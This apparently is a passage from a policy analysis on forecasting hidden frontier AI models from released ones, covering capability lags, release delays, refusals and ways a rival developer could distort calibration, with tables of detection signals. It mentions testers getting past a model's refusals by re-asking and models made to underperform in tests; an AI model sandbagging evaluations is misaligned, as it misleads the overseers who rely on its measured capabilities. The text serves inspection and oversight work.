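Estimates of the lag in months have stayed close to Epoch AI's average. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a late 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) suggested that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

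### Lags in index points and compute

The next table converts lags into ECI points at 14 to 15 points a year, then into the extra compute a developer would need to close the gap without improving its methods. The central figure uses the Llama slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the range uses the steepest and flattest slopes for a single Llama generation, 12.8 and 6.5.

| Lag | ECI points | Equivalent compute factor | Range |
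|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7–5.0 | 3 | 2–6 |
| 6 months | 7.0–7.5 | 5 | 3–14 |
| 8 months | 9.3–10.0 | 9 | 5–35 |

The range accounts for uncertainty about the slope and the rate of progress, but not about the lag itself. For V4 Pro, the choice of tests alone moved the estimated lag from two months to eight. The rate also applies only to the period since September 2024, so it can't be used to convert the 14-month lag of May 2024.

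These factors are not developer offsets, because the leading American companies also train with more compute. 80,000 Hours puts the total computing power of the United States at roughly 16 times China's. An eight-month lag could come from smaller training runs, less efficient methods or both. An outsider needs compute figures for the leading models to tell these causes apart, and most closed developers don't publish any.

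### How long developers hold finished models

There is much less evidence about release lags, because outsiders usually learn of an unreleased model only when its developer talks about it. The table gives four cases. The date GPT-4 finished training comes from OpenAI's technical report. The dates for OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician come from Epoch AI's table of models.

| Model | First dated evidence | Public access | Gap |
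|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, first announcement | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, AISI's results | At first only selected organisations | Unclear |
| AI co-mathematician | 8 May 2026, publication | None by late May 2026 | Open |

The seven-month and four-month gaps measure slightly different things. OpenAI spent part of the seven months testing and improving GPT-4, so the August 2022 model was not as good as the one it released. The four-month gap for o3 is a minimum, since OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it. All four cases come from American companies, so they may be a poor guide to how long DeepSeek or Alibaba waits to release a finished model.

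Until OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its best public reasoning model was o1, with an ECI of 142.8. The released o3 has an ECI of 147.3. If the version announced earlier was equally good, OpenAI had a model 4.5 points better than o1 for at least four months before outsiders could test it. At the recent rate of progress, a gain of 4.5 points also takes about four months.

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every six months and releases each one four months later. Two thirds of the time, it has an unreleased model one generation ahead of its public one. At the recent rate of progress, each generation adds about 7 ECI points, so the developer's best model leads its public one by about 5 points on average, or four months of progress.

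An outsider that knows nothing about the hidden model's compute should add the model's whole lead over released models. If the outsider knows the compute, it should add only the part of the lead that comes from better methods, because the curve already accounts for the size of the run. Efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year, so over a release lag of four to seven months, better methods multiply effective compute by 1.4 to 2.8.

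The lead can be much larger for a particular skill. CAISI ran the same tests on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, a later, publicly available Anthropic model.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private software engineering) | 60.7% | 80.1% | 0.96 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 38.1% | 57.2% | 0.78 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 48.4% | 65.6% | 0.71 |
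| SWE-bench Verified (public software engineering) | 87.1% | 89.6% | 0.24 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 79.5% | 83.0% | 0.23 |

An outsider with access only to Opus 4.8 would have estimated the scientific ability of Anthropic's best model almost correctly but badly underestimated its ability to attack software. Using the common slope of about 0.8, the gaps on the two cyber tests are equivalent to roughly 8 to 9 times as much compute. This conversion is rough because the slope comes from a test of general knowledge. A company that worries about misuse has most reason to hold back the models that are best at dangerous tasks, and those are the tasks on which an inspector most wants to predict performance.

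### How selection biases the fit

A developer can choose not to release a run that goes badly, so its released models may be better than its average run. Suppose a rival's runs scatter around its true curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and it releases only the better half at each level of compute. The released models then lie 0.40 above the curve on average, and their standard deviation shrinks to 0.30. An outsider who fits a curve to them gets an offset that is too high and intervals that are too narrow. The invented rival's model at 10²⁶ FLOP had a forecast of 88%, but the average run of that size would score about 83%.

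Whether to correct for the bias toward better runs depends on the question. If inspectors want to know what a rival could have achieved with a given amount of compute, they should leave the bias in, since the rival would also pick the better of its secret runs. If the rival has only one run of that size under way, the correction makes sense. Very large runs may need less correction, because a company that has spent so much on a model is more likely to release it even if it disappoints.

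Withholding the strongest models has the opposite effect, and it both lowers and bends the curve. Suppose a rival's true line gives logits of 0.4 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁵ and 2.0 at 10²⁶, again with a spread of 0.5, and the rival holds back every model that scores above 77% (a logit of 1.2). It then releases nearly all its models at 10²⁴ FLOP but only the weaker half of those at 10²⁵. The released models average 0.34 and 0.80, so the fitted slope is 0.46 instead of 0.8. Extending the fitted line to 10²⁶ FLOP gives 78%, while the true average is 88%.

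The outsider would see a curve that flattens as compute rises, as it would with diminishing returns. Taking the slope from other developers raises the forecast to about 85%, but this helps less if those developers withhold their best models for the same reason.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best released closed models by four months. It warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so the lag behind the best closed models may be longer.

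### Public versions that refuse

A released model may refuse tasks it can do. If a test counts refusals as failures, a model that could solve 70% of the tasks but refuses a fifth of them scores 56%. That lowers its log-odds by 0.61, which an outsider using the common slope would attribute to nearly six times less compute.

CAISI and AISI avoided part of this problem by testing American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, meaning the filters and monitors that run outside the model in public versions. An agency can arrange this with companies in its own country, but a rival abroad is unlikely to agree. The refusals trained into the models stayed active in CAISI's tests, so its scores may still be somewhat low.

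Open weights make a model easier to test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have given the testers a different version from the public one. The model refused none of the exploit-writing tasks. V4 Pro occasionally refused short cyber tasks in AISI's tests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Even without refusals, a tester can underestimate what a model can do. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI did not use the prompt that Z.ai recommends. With that prompt, it scored 97.8% on one test. Because that score is so close to the maximum, a five-point drop would be 1.2 in log-odds, equivalent to a factor of more than 30 in compute at the common slope. To rule out errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced some of the developer's own results, which any outsider can also do.

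### What a rival could gain by distorting the calibration

The biases described so far come from ordinary business decisions, but a rival that knows an outsider is fitting its curve might also distort the fit on purpose. The simplest way would be to release weaker models, which it could do by keeping its best recipe for internal use or by releasing each model a generation late. If the invented rival lowered the scores of all its public models by 0.5 in log-odds, the forecast for its hidden run would fall from 88% to 82%, which is what the original curve would predict for a run with a quarter of the compute.

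A developer that deliberately released weak models would lose sales. Companies want their public models to look as good as possible, and the six-month difference between DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks and CAISI's shows how strong that incentive can be. A curve fitted to flattering scores overestimates a hidden model's capability, which is the safer error for an inspector. Deliberately weak releases are more plausible from a developer that doesn't depend on sales or whose government covers the loss.

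A rival has less to lose by misreporting compute, since customers rarely care how much a model took to train. Overstating compute leads inspectors to underestimate a hidden model and can also hide the training run. Suppose the rival trained its largest public model with 10²⁵ FLOP but claims 3 × 10²⁵. The extra 2 × 10²⁵ accounts for computing that went into a secret model, so inspectors who add up the rival's computing find nothing missing. If the rival had tripled all its claims, as in the earlier example, inspectors who suspected the secret run anyway would expect the model to score 74% instead of 81%.

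A developer might understate the compute used in a declared run for example to keep the run below a legal threshold. Doing so leaves more chip time unexplained, so it is a poor way to hide a second run.

A rival could also disclose less without lying. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without a parameter count, benchmark scores or any plan to open the weights, according to OhmyNews. Customers could use it only through a monthly subscription, with no pay-as-you-go API. Three months earlier, Alibaba had said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The change leaves outsiders without a good calibration point for Alibaba's newest generation, though commercial motives are enough to explain it.

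### Observations that would expose a distortion

Each distortion leaves traces that the rival doesn't fully control.

| Distortion | Effect on the forecast for a hidden model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the best models | Too low | Research results or cyberattacks that no public model can reproduce |
| Releasing models late | Too low | Training data that end long before the release date |
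| Overstating compute | Too low | Claimed runs that add up to more than the chips could do |
| Understating compute | Too high if inspectors measure the hidden run from chips | Chip time that no declared work explains |
| Making a model underperform in tests | Too low | Higher scores from anonymous accounts, or after a little further training of the open weights |
| Training for public benchmarks | Too high | Much lower scores on private tests |

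The data cut-off is easy to check. A developer can't finish training a model before the last event in its training data, so it can't have held the finished model for longer than the time between that event and the release. A short interval is good evidence against a long delay, unless the developer added recent text to an old model shortly before releasing it. A long interval is only weak evidence of a delay, because training and testing also take time.

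Overstated compute is harder to expose if the rival has plenty of chips, since even inflated claims may fit within its capacity. The speed and price of a closed model's public service give some idea of how many parameters are active, which limits what the rival can claim. If the weights are open, the rival can exaggerate only the number of training tokens.

The outsider can also protect its forecast without proving anything. Good training methods are public, so a capable rival can copy them, and several open-weight developers have shown what they achieve with a known amount of compute. If the rival's released models appear much less efficient than the open developers' models, the outsider can use the open developers' offset as a minimum for the hidden run. In the example with the tripled claims, the rival's apparent compute factor was 1.1. If good open developers reached 3, using their offset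 would bring the forecast for the hidden run back up from 74% to about 81%.

This minimum does not protect against a rival whose hidden methods are better than anything public. To detect such a rival, an outsider needs evidence from inside the company or from the hidden model's work. Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician because the company published an account of it, but a rival that wanted to hide its model would publish nothing. It might still use the model to write software, do research or attack networks, and other people may notice the results before they can test the model.
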